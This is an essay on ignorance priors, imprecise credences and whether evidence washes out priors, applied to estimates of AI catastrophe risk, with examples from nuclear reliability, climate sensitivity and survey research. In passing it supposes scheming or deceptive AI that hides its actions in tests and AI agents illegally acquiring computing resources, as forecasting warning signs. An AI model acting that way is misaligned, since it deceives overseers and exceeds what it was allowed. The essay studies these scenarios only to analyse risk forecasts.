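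James Joyce, a philosopher who defends ranges, made a related reply. He treats a range as a set of exact credences, like a committee whose members have different opinions. A member who gives the claim 90% will give heads 90% if the coin shows "positive" and 10% if it shows "not positive". The range for heads is the same in both cases, but the members' opinions move in opposite directions, so the two results don't put us in the same state of belief. Before seeing the coin, each member expects their credence in heads to average one half.

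Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that this doesn't save Joyce's account. Van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires our present credences to agree with the ones we expect to hold later. Topey argues that combining the principle with Joyce's account can lead to inconsistent beliefs, so a defender of ranges has to reject the principle or accept an exact credence in White's case.

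### The two bets

The most influential objection to ranges concerns how people act on them. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga sees no symmetry to which indifference could apply, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems natural for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

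He then offers two bets, one right after the other. With Bet A, you lose $10 if the next object is toothpaste and win $15 if it isn't. With Bet B, you win $15 if it is toothpaste and lose $10 if it isn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. A person with an exact credence will never refuse both, because Bet A is worth taking if their credence in toothpaste is below 60% and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%.

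With a range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of Bet A is anywhere from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5. The natural rule allows her to accept or refuse it. The same goes for Bet B, so she may refuse both and miss a certain gain of $5. A government could make the same mistake by turning down an investment that pays if AI stalls, and then one that pays if it doesn't, when together they were sure to make a profit.

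Some defenders of ranges accept this result. Elga reports that the philosopher Isaac Levi saw no obligation to use the same probabilities in two separate decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, avoids the argument by treating a range as a case of vagueness, like baldness, which has no exact cutoff in number of hairs. One could then say that refusing both bets is wrong because it is wrong however we make the credence exact.

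Another way out is a stricter rule that evaluates bets at the middle of the range, here 45%. Elga objects that if the evidence can't justify a credence of exactly 45%, it can't justify betting as if it did. Elga (2012) later reports, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, an example by Sarah Moss in which someone who follows the midpoint rule bets in a way that nobody with an exact credence would. The rule therefore has the drawbacks of an exact number without all of its benefits.

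Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the cautious rule of judging each option by the lowest expected value any probability in the range gives it, and choosing the option whose lowest value is highest. Someone who follows this rule and thinks ahead will take both bets. She knows that if she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B, because Bet B alone might have a negative expected value. If she accepts Bet A, adding Bet B turns a risky position into a certain $5. Elga concedes that the cautious rule escapes his argument.

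But he points out that it can require people to pay to avoid information. Suppose we can bet on heads with White's coin, winning $110 or losing $100. The coin is fair, so the bet is worth $5 on average. If we look at the word first, our credence in heads spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1, the lowest expected value becomes a loss of $100, and under the rule we must refuse the bet. Someone who knows this in advance would pay up to $5 not to look.

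Elga argues that credences should be exact, but he doesn't say which exact credence to hold. He explicitly allows that two rational people with the same evidence might have different ones, so his argument doesn't support indifference even if it is right. Carr (2019) also prefers exact credences, but thinks that people can be uncertain about which credence their evidence supports. She claims that exact credences combined with this uncertainty can do everything a range was supposed to do, and do it better.

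*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a 2026 forum post that shares its title with Elga's paper, uses his argument to dismiss the worry that we know too little about the long-run effects of our actions to prefer any of them on altruistic grounds. That worry depends on probability ranges so wide that neither of two actions comes out better.

The choice of rule can matter as much as the range. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if some unprecedented accident happened next year. It is worth buying if the chance of the accident is above 1%. After 70 quiet years, Walley's model with s = 1 gives a range from 0 to 1.4%. The permissive rule allows either decision, the cautious rule requires buying, and the midpoint of 0.7% is too low to justify buying. With s = 2, the midpoint is 1/72, or about 1.4%, which matches the answer from Laplace's rule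 and is high enough to justify buying.

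## Whether evidence removes the effect of the prior

People who use ignorance priors have a general answer to the objections about lists, base measures and start dates. They say that people who start with different priors will end up with similar probabilities once they have enough evidence. Statisticians call this swamping the prior, or washing it out. If it happened with catastrophes, the choice of an initial list of outcomes would hardly matter.

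Evidence swamps the prior when we estimate a rate and the event keeps occurring. Suppose a type of valve fails 20 times in 1,000 tests. An engineer who started with the uniform prior puts the chance of failure in the next test at 21/1,002, or 2.10%. A colleague who started with Jeffreys's prior gets 20.5/1,001, or 2.05%. After 200 failures in 10,000 tests, their estimates are 2.010% and 2.005%.

Only failures close the gap. If the valve passes all 1,000 tests, the two engineers estimate failure probabilities of 0.10% and 0.05%. After a million perfect tests, both estimates are a thousand times lower, but one is still twice the other. A third engineer who used Haldane's rule would get an estimate about 1,000 times lower than the first engineer's after 1,000 perfect tests, and about a million times lower after a million. All three agree that the valve is very safe, but they disagree more and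 more about how safe. The same problem always arises with an unprecedented event, because its record contains no occurrences.

### One event and two priors

Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a single yes-or-no question. Two people who read the evidence alike multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio, L. If their prior odds were O₁ and O₂, the ratio between their posterior odds is

(O₁ × L)/(O₂ × L) = O₁/O₂

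L cancels, so no amount of shared evidence changes the ratio.

The 6.25% and 0.39% that came from splitting a catch-all survival story into four show the effect of the prior. They correspond to odds of 1 to 15 and 1 to 255, which differ by a factor of 17.

| Evidence | Started at 6.25% | Started at 0.39% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1 for safety | 0.00067% | 0.000039% |
| 100 to 1 for safety | 0.067% | 0.0039% |
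| None | 6.25% | 0.39% |
| 100 to 1 for catastrophe | 87% | 28% |
| 10,000 to 1 for catastrophe | 99.85% | 97.5% |

The two people's odds differ by a factor of 17 in every row, but the difference between their probabilities, in percentage points, shrinks in the outer rows. Evidence removes the effect of the prior here only in the sense that, with enough of it, both people become nearly certain of the same answer.

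For many decisions, the difference between 0.067% and 0.0039% doesn't matter. Someone who would act only on a risk above 1%, for example, can ignore it. But when the possible loss is enormous, small probabilities still matter, and so does the ratio between them. A government that would pay $1 billion to remove the risk if it believed the higher figure would pay about $59 million if it believed the lower one.

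A factor of 17 also takes a lot of evidence to make up. By MacAskill's measure of a medical trial, the second person would need the equivalent of two or three independent trials, all pointing towards danger, to get to where the first one started.

### Half a failure

Nuclear engineers have to estimate the chance that safety equipment fails, but good equipment fails so rarely that they have little data. In *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Atwood (1994) explains that an ignorance prior is tempting here because people with "various agendas" will challenge a risk assessment, and a prior that comes from a rule is easy to defend. An ignorance prior would give a government the same advantage against Narayanan and Kapoor's skeptic.

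But Jeffreys's prior can give absurd probabilities. For equipment that either works or fails when called on, it is equivalent to having seen half a failure in one trial, so its average probability of failure is one half. Atwood calls it "ridiculous" to assume that a standby safety system is out of service half the time, fails to start half the time, and then stops running half the time.

His solution, the *constrained noninformative prior*, combines Jeffreys's rule with maximum entropy. The analyst supplies an average failure probability, p₀, from whatever rough knowledge is available. Then she switches to a scale on which the data measure every value about equally precisely. For a failure probability p, this is the arcsine of √p. A uniform distribution on that scale is Jeffreys's prior, which serves as the base measure. Finally, she finds the distribution with the greatest entropy on that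 scale among those that have the average p₀. Its density in terms of p is proportional to

e^(bp)/√(p(1 − p))

where b is set to give the right average, and is negative when p₀ is below one half. So the engineer's knowledge determines the average, and the rule determines only how widely the probability spreads around it.

For failures over time, the result is simpler. If the analyst expects λ₀ failures a year, the prior is equivalent to having seen half a failure in 1/(2λ₀) years. After n failures in t years, the estimated yearly rate is

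(n + ½)/(t + 1/(2λ₀))

Atwood published the constrained noninformative prior in the journal article *Constrained Noninformative Priors in Risk Assessment* (1996). The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003) included it in guidance for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and it became the most common prior of its type in nuclear risk work.

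Atwood's example is a system that pumps water into a reactor when the normal supply fails. His team used records from 1987 to 1993 to check whether the system's reliability had changed. Pooling all seven years gave a 5.8% chance that the system would fail when needed. When they analysed each year separately with Jeffreys's prior, the estimated chance of failure was higher in every year than in the pooled data. The system can fail in several ways, and each year had little data on each of them, so the prior pulled the estimated probability of each towards 50%.

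The worst estimate was for 1993, when plants needed the system unexpectedly only twice. It was not out for maintenance either time, but Jeffreys's prior puts the probability that it would be at 0.5/3, or 17%. Over the full record, it was out one time in 63. When Atwood based his prior's average on that record, the estimate for 1993 fell to about 2%. His team could then show the results to their customer without having to explain implausible numbers.

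In this case a record supplied the average. Without one, two analysts can choose different averages. Suppose one expects a failure every 1,000 years and the other every 10,000. After 20 years without a failure, the formula gives estimates of about 1 in 1,040 and 1 in 10,040 a year, which are still almost tenfold apart. A single failure would triple both estimates and leave the ratio unchanged. The estimates come within a factor of two of each other only after 4,000 years without a failure. A fleet of 100 reactors with the same equipment collects that much experience in 40 years, but for humanity as a whole there is only one history to observe.

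When there have been no failures, engineers often look elsewhere for information. Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, describe three approaches. An analyst can accept a deliberately pessimistic estimate, for example with Jeffreys's prior. She can use records from similar equipment, which is often more accurate. If she has only a general figure for that kind of equipment, she can use it as the mean of a constrained prior. The last two approaches need a reference class, which Narayanan and Kapoor say we lack for extinction by AI.

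### How much the planet warms

Climate scientists have had a similar dispute about *climate sensitivity*, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The feedback parameter is the extra heat the Earth sends into space for each degree of warming. Sensitivity is about 3.7 divided by the feedback parameter, so a small feedback parameter means high sensitivity. As with van Fraassen's cubes, someone who knows nothing can spread probability evenly over either quantity.

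In *Constraining climate forecasts*, Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005) showed that the choice of prior can strongly affect the result when the observations are weak. Lewis's critical account, *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (2014), describes an earlier graph by two of the team, David Frame and Myles Allen. In it, the upper limit on climate sensitivity was very high with a prior uniform in sensitivity and low with one uniform in feedback. Frame and colleagues proposed making the prior uniform in whatever quantity we want to estimate.

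The climate scientist James Annan objected that this rule gives contradictory results. In *Comment on Frame et al* (2006), he considers a positive quantity X, measured as 2 with an error of 0.5. If we want to estimate X, the rule gives a 2.3% probability that X is above 3, but if we want to estimate X⁴, it gives a 7.8% probability that X⁴ is above 81, which is the same claim. He added that a uniform prior doesn't represent ignorance, since it makes a value between 10 and 20 ten times as probable as one between 2.5 and 3.5.

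Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, measured the effect of the prior by applying three priors to the same data, the observed warming since the nineteenth century. The first two are uniform between fixed limits. The third, a half-Cauchy distribution, falls off slowly, so it gives some probability to very high values of either quantity. The second column below is derived from their priors, and the other columns are their results.

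| Prior | Probability of more than 5 °C, before the data | Median after the data | 5–95% range after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in sensitivity | 52% | 2.1 °C | 1.2–6.3 °C |
| Uniform in feedback | 4% | 1.5 °C | 1.0–3.1 °C |
| Half-Cauchy | 50% | 2.0 °C | 1.1–5.0 °C |

The lower limits are nearly the same, but the upper limit is twice as high with the first prior as with the second. The upper limit matters most to anyone worried about extreme warming.

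The data don't set a firm upper limit on climate sensitivity. Greenhouse gases have heated the planet while particles from air pollution have cooled it, and nobody knows exactly by how much. The more of the heating the particles cancelled, the more sensitive the climate must be to have warmed as much as it did. The record fits both a very sensitive climate and a less sensitive one, so the probability of each depends heavily on the prior.

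The uniform priors also need an upper limit, which Annan and Hargreaves set at 10 °C because other researchers had. With data on the last ice age, or on yearly changes in the heat that the Earth gives off, raising this limit would raise the resulting estimate indefinitely. According to *ipcc ar4 comments* (2007), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had acknowledged part of this problem in its 2007 report by accepting that even uniform priors "require an expert assessment of possible range".

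Annan and Hargreaves also object to Jeffreys's rule, because it can give zero probability to possibilities that the observations give no information about. They don't think our inability to observe something is a good reason to rule it out. This would be a serious fault in a prior for a danger that we can't detect in today's data.

They use a stopwatch example to show the effect of ignoring better information. Someone drops a stone from head height, and a colleague times the fall at 0.60 seconds, with a typical error of 0.25 seconds. If all fall times were equally likely beforehand, there would be a 16% chance that the person who dropped the stone is under 60 centimetres tall and a 16% chance that he is over 3.5 metres tall. (They give 4.5 metres, but their formula gives 3.5.) If we start instead from the known distribution of men's heights, the measurement changes almost nothing. Weak evidence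 leaves any prior nearly unchanged. This is fine when the prior is based on thousands of measured men, but the same would happen with a prior based on an arbitrary scale.

The disagreement over sensitivity has narrowed because researchers have combined different kinds of evidence. Annan and Hargreaves did this in an earlier paper, *Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity*, and put the probability of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C at under 5%. A large assessment for the World Climate Research Programme in 2020 used a prior uniform in feedbacks and checked the result with one uniform in sensitivity. The second prior raised the upper end of the 5–95% range from about 4.7 °C to about 5.7 °C, a much smaller change than in the table. The IPCC's 2021 report also combined several lines of evidence, and judged a sensitivity between 2 and 5 °C very likely.

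So the defence partly succeeds for climate sensitivity. Evidence from clouds, ice ages and recent warming makes some values more probable than others. Past warming and cooling of several degrees is evidence about high sensitivity, even though nobody has lived through a doubling of carbon dioxide.

### Short descriptions

A prior that gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions seems to avoid the need to choose a scale or a list of outcomes. To measure the length of a description, we write the hypothesis as a computer program that produces its predictions. If the shortest such program is K bits long, the hypothesis gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Hubinger's count of programs relied on the same idea.

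The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Suppose a theory that predicts doom takes 20 bits in one language and 30 in another, while a theory that predicts safety takes 30 in the first and 20 in the second. The prior odds on doom are then 1,024 to 1 in the first language and 1 to 1,024 in the second. A theorem limits how much a theory's length can differ between languages. Adding a translator to a program written in the first language lets it run in the second, so the theory's shortest program in the second can be longer by at most the length of the translator.

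This limit is reassuring when data keep coming. If the translators are 1,000 bits long and each observation favours the true theory by one bit, a few thousand observations will outweigh any choice of language. But the limit is little help to someone with hardly any data. The 17-fold gap between our two people is only about four bits, so a limit of 1,000 bits does not rule it out.

A 2026 forum essay builds on this to argue that unprecedented catastrophes don't have what its author calls *canonical* probabilities. A probability is canonical if it is about the same in every reasonable scientific framework, given the available evidence. The probability of a huge asteroid impact is canonical, although no human has seen one, because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it and all reasonable models will converge.

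The author's example of two frameworks comes from a dispute about superintelligence. Bostrom has compared building it to a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise die, since everyone alive today will die anyway. Yudkowsky replied with a parable in which people welcome an approaching asteroid because they hope it will make them immortal. The author imagines each view as a programming language. In Yudkowsky's language, an AI that pursues the wrong goals might be a basic concept, which would make doom easy to describe. In Bostrom's, doom might need a long description, while a future in which institutions keep AI stable would need only a short one. The author doesn't claim that either man reasons this way, and notes that Bostrom treats the probability of doom as an input and tries values from 1% to 99%.

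### The same history, with two endings

The essay's central claim is that present evidence doesn't determine which language to use. A theory that predicts doom and a theory that predicts safety can both fit everything that has happened in AI so far. The likelihood ratio between them is then about 1, so the posterior is about the same as the prior, and another year without catastrophe barely changes the probabilities.

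This argument doesn't hold for every pair of theories. The theory that the sun will rise tomorrow and the theory that it has always risen but won't tomorrow fit the past equally well, but nobody takes the second seriously, because describing the change takes extra bits in any sensible language. A likelihood ratio of 1 is therefore not enough to make a probability depend on the framework. The frameworks must also disagree about which ending is simpler. They probably do for AI, where thoughtful people regard opposite outcomes as the default, but this is an observation about people and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

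One commenter objected that evidence about AI is abundant. Intelligent aliens who had never been hit by a meteor could still use physics to work out what would happen if they saw one the size of the Moon heading for their planet. Similarly, the commenter argued, we can learn an enormous amount from algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and people who argue about doom do appeal to such facts. With unlimited patience, an ideal reasoner could use them to remove the effect of every prior that bears on the question. It could even simulate a million civilisations atom by atom as they built superintelligence.

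The author agreed about the meteor, because its mechanism is known, but people disagree about the mechanism in the case of AI. More data help only if the rival theories predict different data. If doom through deceptive AI and safety through stable institutions both predict exactly the algorithms and economies we see, facts about those algorithms and economies have a likelihood ratio of 1, however many we collect. The author added that unlimited computing power wouldn't supply the missing evidence, because the reasoner still wouldn't know which laws to simulate.

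The commenter is right that many facts bear on AI risk, and the author's answer depends heavily on the word "exactly". People who expect deceptive AI and people who don't should assign different probabilities to a model hiding its actions in a test it can't recognise, so seeing that result would change both groups' estimates. But the commenter goes too far in expecting it to remove the effect of their priors. If both groups interpret the result the same way, the 17-fold gap between them remains, however much they have learned.

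Two people with different priors may also interpret the same evidence differently. The author imagines a new AI model that finds a great many unknown security flaws in software. One person may see a dangerous weapon, and another a tool for repairing the flaws before criminals use them. If the first person's odds of doom start 17 times higher than the second's, and she triples hers while he cuts his to a third, the gap grows to 153-fold.

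The author describes the gap as a random walk, with some news widening it and some narrowing it. If each piece of news changes a 17-fold gap by a factor of 1.1 and all of it narrows the gap, the two people agree after about 30 pieces. If 45% of the news widens the gap, they need about 300 pieces on average, and if 49% does, about 1,500. If more than half does, the gap tends to grow. The author writes that the wait grows "superexponentially" as the share of news that widens the gap, q, approaches half. In this simple model, the wait grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − 2q), though it still has no upper limit.

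The author also asked what would count as doom even if someone could simulate the future perfectly. Existential catastrophe is commonly defined as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no finite simulation can confirm that a loss is permanent, because people might recover later. Any program that sorts futures into doom and safety has to stop at some point, so it will misclassify some of them. This is a real difficulty for broad definitions, but a narrower one, such as nobody being alive on 1 January 2100, largely avoids it.

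The essay proposes that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs and what each would mean. They might agree, for example, that an AI would illegally acquire $100 million of computing resources before any catastrophe. The author expects estimates to converge once such agreements exist. But suppose our two people agree that such an acquisition has a 90% chance of happening by 2035 if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if not. If it happens, their estimates of 6.25% and 0.39% rise to 37.5% and 3.4%. If it doesn't, they fall to 0.74% and 0.04%. Their odds differ by a factor of 17 in both cases, because people who agree on what the evidence means multiply their odds by the same number.

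Agreed warning signs would still keep the gap from growing, and some may occur often enough for researchers to estimate their rate. For example, they could count how often AI agents take resources that nobody gave them, and after enough cases even people with very different priors would agree on the frequency. Atwood's team similarly estimated the failure rate of a whole cooling system from separate records of its valves, starts and repairs, which was possible because engineers knew how these failures combine to disable the system. There is no such record of how often a theft of computing power leads to the end of humanity, so the two people would still rely on their priors for that step.

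## Whether an ignorance prior is anything more than a judgment

Shared evidence leaves the ratio between two people's odds unchanged, so a skeptic will want to know what each prior is based on. The principle of indifference was supposed to provide a basis other than past cases, a model or somebody's opinion. It may never do so, because spreading probability over a list of outcomes requires a justification for the list, and that always seems to be one of those three.

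Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a subjective estimate still needs an inductive or a deductive basis, and that calling it subjective only saves the forecaster from explaining it. A forecaster with neither basis can only make up a number. On this view, an ignorance prior that draws on neither past cases nor a model is also a made-up number, even though a formula produces it.

### What justifies the list

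Suppose the gambler finds a brick instead of a die. It has six faces and she has no record of throws, but she won't give each face a probability of one sixth, because she can see that the faces differ in size and knows that a thrown brick usually lands on one of the large ones. So when she gives each face of a die one sixth, she is relying on the number of faces and also on a crude physical model, in which the faces are alike in the ways that affect how the die lands.

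But the model doesn't give her the one sixth. Suppose she learns that someone loaded the die so that one face comes up half the time and each of the others a tenth of the time, but not which face it is. She is now certain that sixes don't come up one time in six in the long run, because the rate is either 1/2 or 1/10. Her probability for a six on the first roll is still

1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/6

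A long record of this die's rolls, or a complete model of it, would put the chance of a six at 1/2 or 1/10. The first 1/6 in the sum is her probability that the six is the loaded face, and she uses that number because she has no reason to suspect one face more than another. If she knew that cheats prefer to load the six, she would have to raise it. She needs some physics to list the possible cases, but she gives them equal probabilities only because of her ignorance.

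The 51% chance of extinction by AI before 2100 combines a record, a model and a prior. It is 74/(70 + 74 + 1), where 74 is the number of years ahead and 70 is the number of years without extinction since the Dartmouth workshop. Those 70 years are inductive evidence, but somebody chose to start counting at the workshop. Treating all the years as trials of the same kind is a doubtful model. The uniform prior supplies the 1 and the rule for combining the three numbers. Using that prior is also a choice, since Haldane's rule gives 0.7% for the same 70 years.

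With an AI's goals, there is no object to inspect and no record of past cases. Indifference gave Carlsmith's schemers a probability of anywhere from 25% to almost 100%, depending on how the possible kinds of AI were listed. A researcher could justify one of these lists by working out how many settings of a network's parameters produce each kind, but then she would be relying on a model instead of indifference. Until someone does this, choosing a list is a matter of judgment, and that choice almost entirely determines the answer.

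### A rule that anyone can check

Defenders of ignorance priors can accept all this and still say that a rule differs from an opinion. When Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, a critic can doubt him but has no calculation to examine. Grossi gave the calculation behind his 9.375%, so a critic could challenge the split it uses by counting cases. That objection doesn't depend on who Grossi is or how good his forecasting record is.

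Many doubts about P(doom) concern the people who give the figures. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that believing AI can change the world is one of the main reasons people become AI researchers, so the profession selects for that belief. They also think a high P(doom) has become a way for people who work on AI safety to signal commitment. A number that anyone can recompute avoids some of this suspicion. The list used to compute the number may still reflect what its author happens to have studied, but critics can see it and add to it.

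Defenders of ignorance priors also answer the complaint that somebody must choose the list of possible outcomes. They reply that induction requires somebody to choose a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that this choice comes down to the analyst's intuition. If one intuitive choice were enough to turn a method into judgment, car insurance would rest on judgment too, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have to drop induction from their list of ways to estimate a probability.

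So the complaint has to be about degree. An insurer's choice of past drivers changes the estimate only modestly, and later claims will reveal a bad choice. The choice of start date alone moved the probability of extinction by AI from 0.025% to 98.7%, and no later data will correct it. An ignorance prior is a ground separate from judgment where every informed person would accept the same list, as with the die. Where informed people would choose different lists, the number is no better supported than the choice, so an author who reports only the number is reporting a judgment.

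Showing the calculation is worthwhile even if an ignorance prior is only a judgment, but other methods allow it too. A forecaster who publishes her probability for each of the four layers in "AI Survival Stories" is just as open as one who uses an ignorance prior, and she can also use what she knows about each layer.

### Equal shares inside people's judgments

Judgments also contain ignorance priors, often without the forecaster noticing. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, compared asking for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week with asking for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities and a probability of 1/2, while the second suggests seven possibilities and a probability of 1/7.

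They gave 94 people this question and two like it. When the wording suggested the longer list, 49% of answers were an equal share of that list, compared with 19% when it suggested only two possibilities. The effect remained in another experiment, where people had relevant information. They learned that a company would offer jobs to 10 of 100 applicants, and read a letter describing one applicant as bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. Their median estimate of her chance of an offer was 40% with the wording that suggested two possibilities and 23% with the other wording.

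The wording seemed to affect choices as well. People could take $10 or gamble on winning $50 if a certain company's shares rose more than those of any of the other 29 companies in the Dow Jones index. The gamble is worth $25 on average if the chance of winning is 1/2, and $1.67 if it is 1/30. With the two-way wording 23% gambled, compared with 11% with the other wording.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated these experiments with 603 Americans after registering their analysis in advance. A simple model helps to read the results. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a stated probability as a mixture of the support a person sees for the event and an equal share of the list. If s is the support, n the number of outcomes on the list and w the weight on the equal share,

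stated probability = (1 − w) × s + w/n

If the two wordings change only the equal share, the average answers differ by w times the difference between the two equal shares. The last column of the table gives w, estimated this way from Ding and Feldman's averages.

| Event | Equal share, two-way wording / longer list | Average answer, two-way wording / longer list | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
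| Sunday is the hottest day next week | 50% / 14% | 31.9% / 26.7% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 50% / 14% | 27.7% / 25.1% | 8% |
| IBM rises most of 30 companies | 50% / 3% | 19.8% / 18.0% | 4% |
| The warmest day falls on a weekday | 50% / 71% | 56.8% / 66.9% | 47% |
| The applicant gets one of 10 offers for 100 people | 50% / 10% | 59.9% / 47.5% | 31% |

The fourth row is the most convincing because its longer list has the higher equal share, and the answers rose instead of falling. For IBM, the difference could easily be chance. The effect on gambling disappeared this time, with 21% gambling under the two-way wording and 24% under the other, though nobody stood to win real money.

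Ding and Feldman compared 11 effects with the originals. One was about as large, seven were smaller and three were undetectable. They call the replication mostly successful, but FORRT's replication database records it as mixed in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. Espinosa (2025), who recommended the paper after peer review, accepted their verdict in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* but noted the weaker effects. People do seem to be pulled towards equal shares when they state probabilities, but the strength of the pull varies too much between questions for any standard correction to remove it.

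Ding and Feldman's participants were members of the public, but Fox and Clemen reported in 2005 that experts' probabilities also shift towards an equal split among the categories they are shown. Asking for a range, as Lohn recommends for other reasons, doesn't solve the problem. In two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people gave lower and upper probabilities, which also depended on the categories listed.

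Fox and Levav suggest in *Partition–Edit–Count* that people arrive at such answers by splitting the possibilities into interchangeable events, striking out those that new information excludes, and counting the rest. Laplace did the same with his three urns, but he checked that his cases were equally possible. Fox and Levav's participants changed their answers when the experimenters grouped the events differently, reworded the problem slightly or added irrelevant information.

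### Answers of fifty-fifty

An answer of 50% may not be a probability. In 1999 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin examined the idea that some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. Ding and Feldman's data contain likely examples. Of the people who got the wording that suggested all 30 companies, 7.6% put IBM's chance of coming first within five percentage points of 50%. They are very unlikely to have thought that IBM had an even chance of beating 29 other companies.

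Answers of 50% from people who don't know usually have little effect on a median but a large effect on a mean. If nine people out of ten put a risk at 2% and the tenth says 50%, the median is 2% and the mean is 6.8%. This may partly explain why the 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%. If a quarter of the respondents had said 50% because they didn't know, and everyone else had said 5%, the mean would have been about 16%. The real answers surely included sincere high estimates too, and the median and mean aren't enough to tell them apart from the "don't know" answers.

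### One chance in thirty million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it changed how the public could answer. It asked 912 college graduates for some of the probabilities it had asked participants to estimate in its 2022 tournament. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures were between the superforecasters' median and the experts'.

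The researchers then asked the same people again in a new format. They listed about ten events with known probabilities, including heads or tails on a coin (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell 750,000-fold, to 1 in 15 million. For extinction by AI it fell 600,000-fold, to 1 in 30 million.

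This differs from the partition dependence in the Sunday question because both formats ask whether one event happens, so the equal share is one half each time. The experiment changed the unit and the examples together, so it doesn't separate their effects. One commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary of the tournament, argued that people mostly see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins, and percentages for events with probabilities of 5% to 95%. Another reader proposed a test that would give the rare examples as percentages and ordinary events as odds.

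The result resembles the problem of choosing a base measure, since percentage points are the natural unit in one format and orders of magnitude in the other. But people who spread their credence evenly over orders of magnitude would have answered near the middle of that scale. The middle of the range from the coin to the president is about 1 in 4,500, and the median answer was thousands of times lower.

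Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave Rodriguez and Harris (2024) further details in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the researchers removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might only mean that the risk was very low. He compared them with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who by his account called herself an optimist in an interview and then put the chance of extinction by AI at perhaps 15%.

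Anchoring on the examples, or using numbers to mean "very unlikely", therefore explains the result better than an ignorance prior does. Most of these people probably had no exact probability in mind, so neither format measures one, and we can't conclude that the public believes the probability is 1 in 30 million.

When Karger spoke in September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement, expected the format to affect them less, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That seems likely, but as a commenter replied, a much smaller effect would still be enormous. If the AI experts' median of 3% fell by a factor of 10,000, it would be about 1 in 330,000.

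### Reading a survey of P(doom)

Even a slight pull towards one half matters when the risk is small. If someone answers 5% to a yes-or-no question about extinction, the weight on one half can be at most 10%, because that weight would produce the entire 5% even if she saw no support for the catastrophe. Three of the five rows of the table have a higher weight. An answer of 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI, allows a weight of at most 0.76%. Equal shares could therefore explain much of a typical AI researcher's figure, but not why a superforecaster's is so far from one half.

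Researchers could measure the pull toward equal shares by asking the same question with lists of different lengths. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the series that includes the 2023 figures, already uses a longer list in one question. As quoted on a Manifold prediction market, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, it asks respondents to divide 100% between five kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to extremely bad, so an equal share is 20%. Someone who thinks the evidence supports 2% for the worst outcome, but puts a weight of 20% on equal shares, would answer 5.6% to this question and 11.6% to a yes-or-no question about the same outcome. An analyst could use the gap of 6 percentage points to calculate the weight and then the 2%. This works only if both questions describe exactly the same outcome and the weight stays the same when the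 list changes.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, criticises the wording of the institute's scenarios for AI progress. The panel gave a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. Respondents who knew nothing would give each of the three scenarios 33%, so a figure near 30% may reflect either considered belief or the number of scenarios offered.

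A forecaster's other answers can also help explain an estimate. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher risks for AI tended to give higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons too. Karger suggested that forecasters disagree about how fragile the world is. They may also use the low end of a percentage scale differently, which would raise or lower all their answers together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. The short-range forecasts will soon be tested against evidence, whereas the long-range ones leave more room for priors and habits of answering.

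The time horizon can matter more than the forecaster's outlook. In a later project, the institute compared a concerned group, who put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, with skeptics who put it at 0.1%. When asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group answered 40% and the skeptics 30%. Karger concluded that they disagree mainly about timing. But both groups may also have drifted towards the middle of the scale because nobody knows much about the next thousand years. To choose between these explanations, one could ask the skeptics for the probability of each outcome separately and the probability that none occurs.

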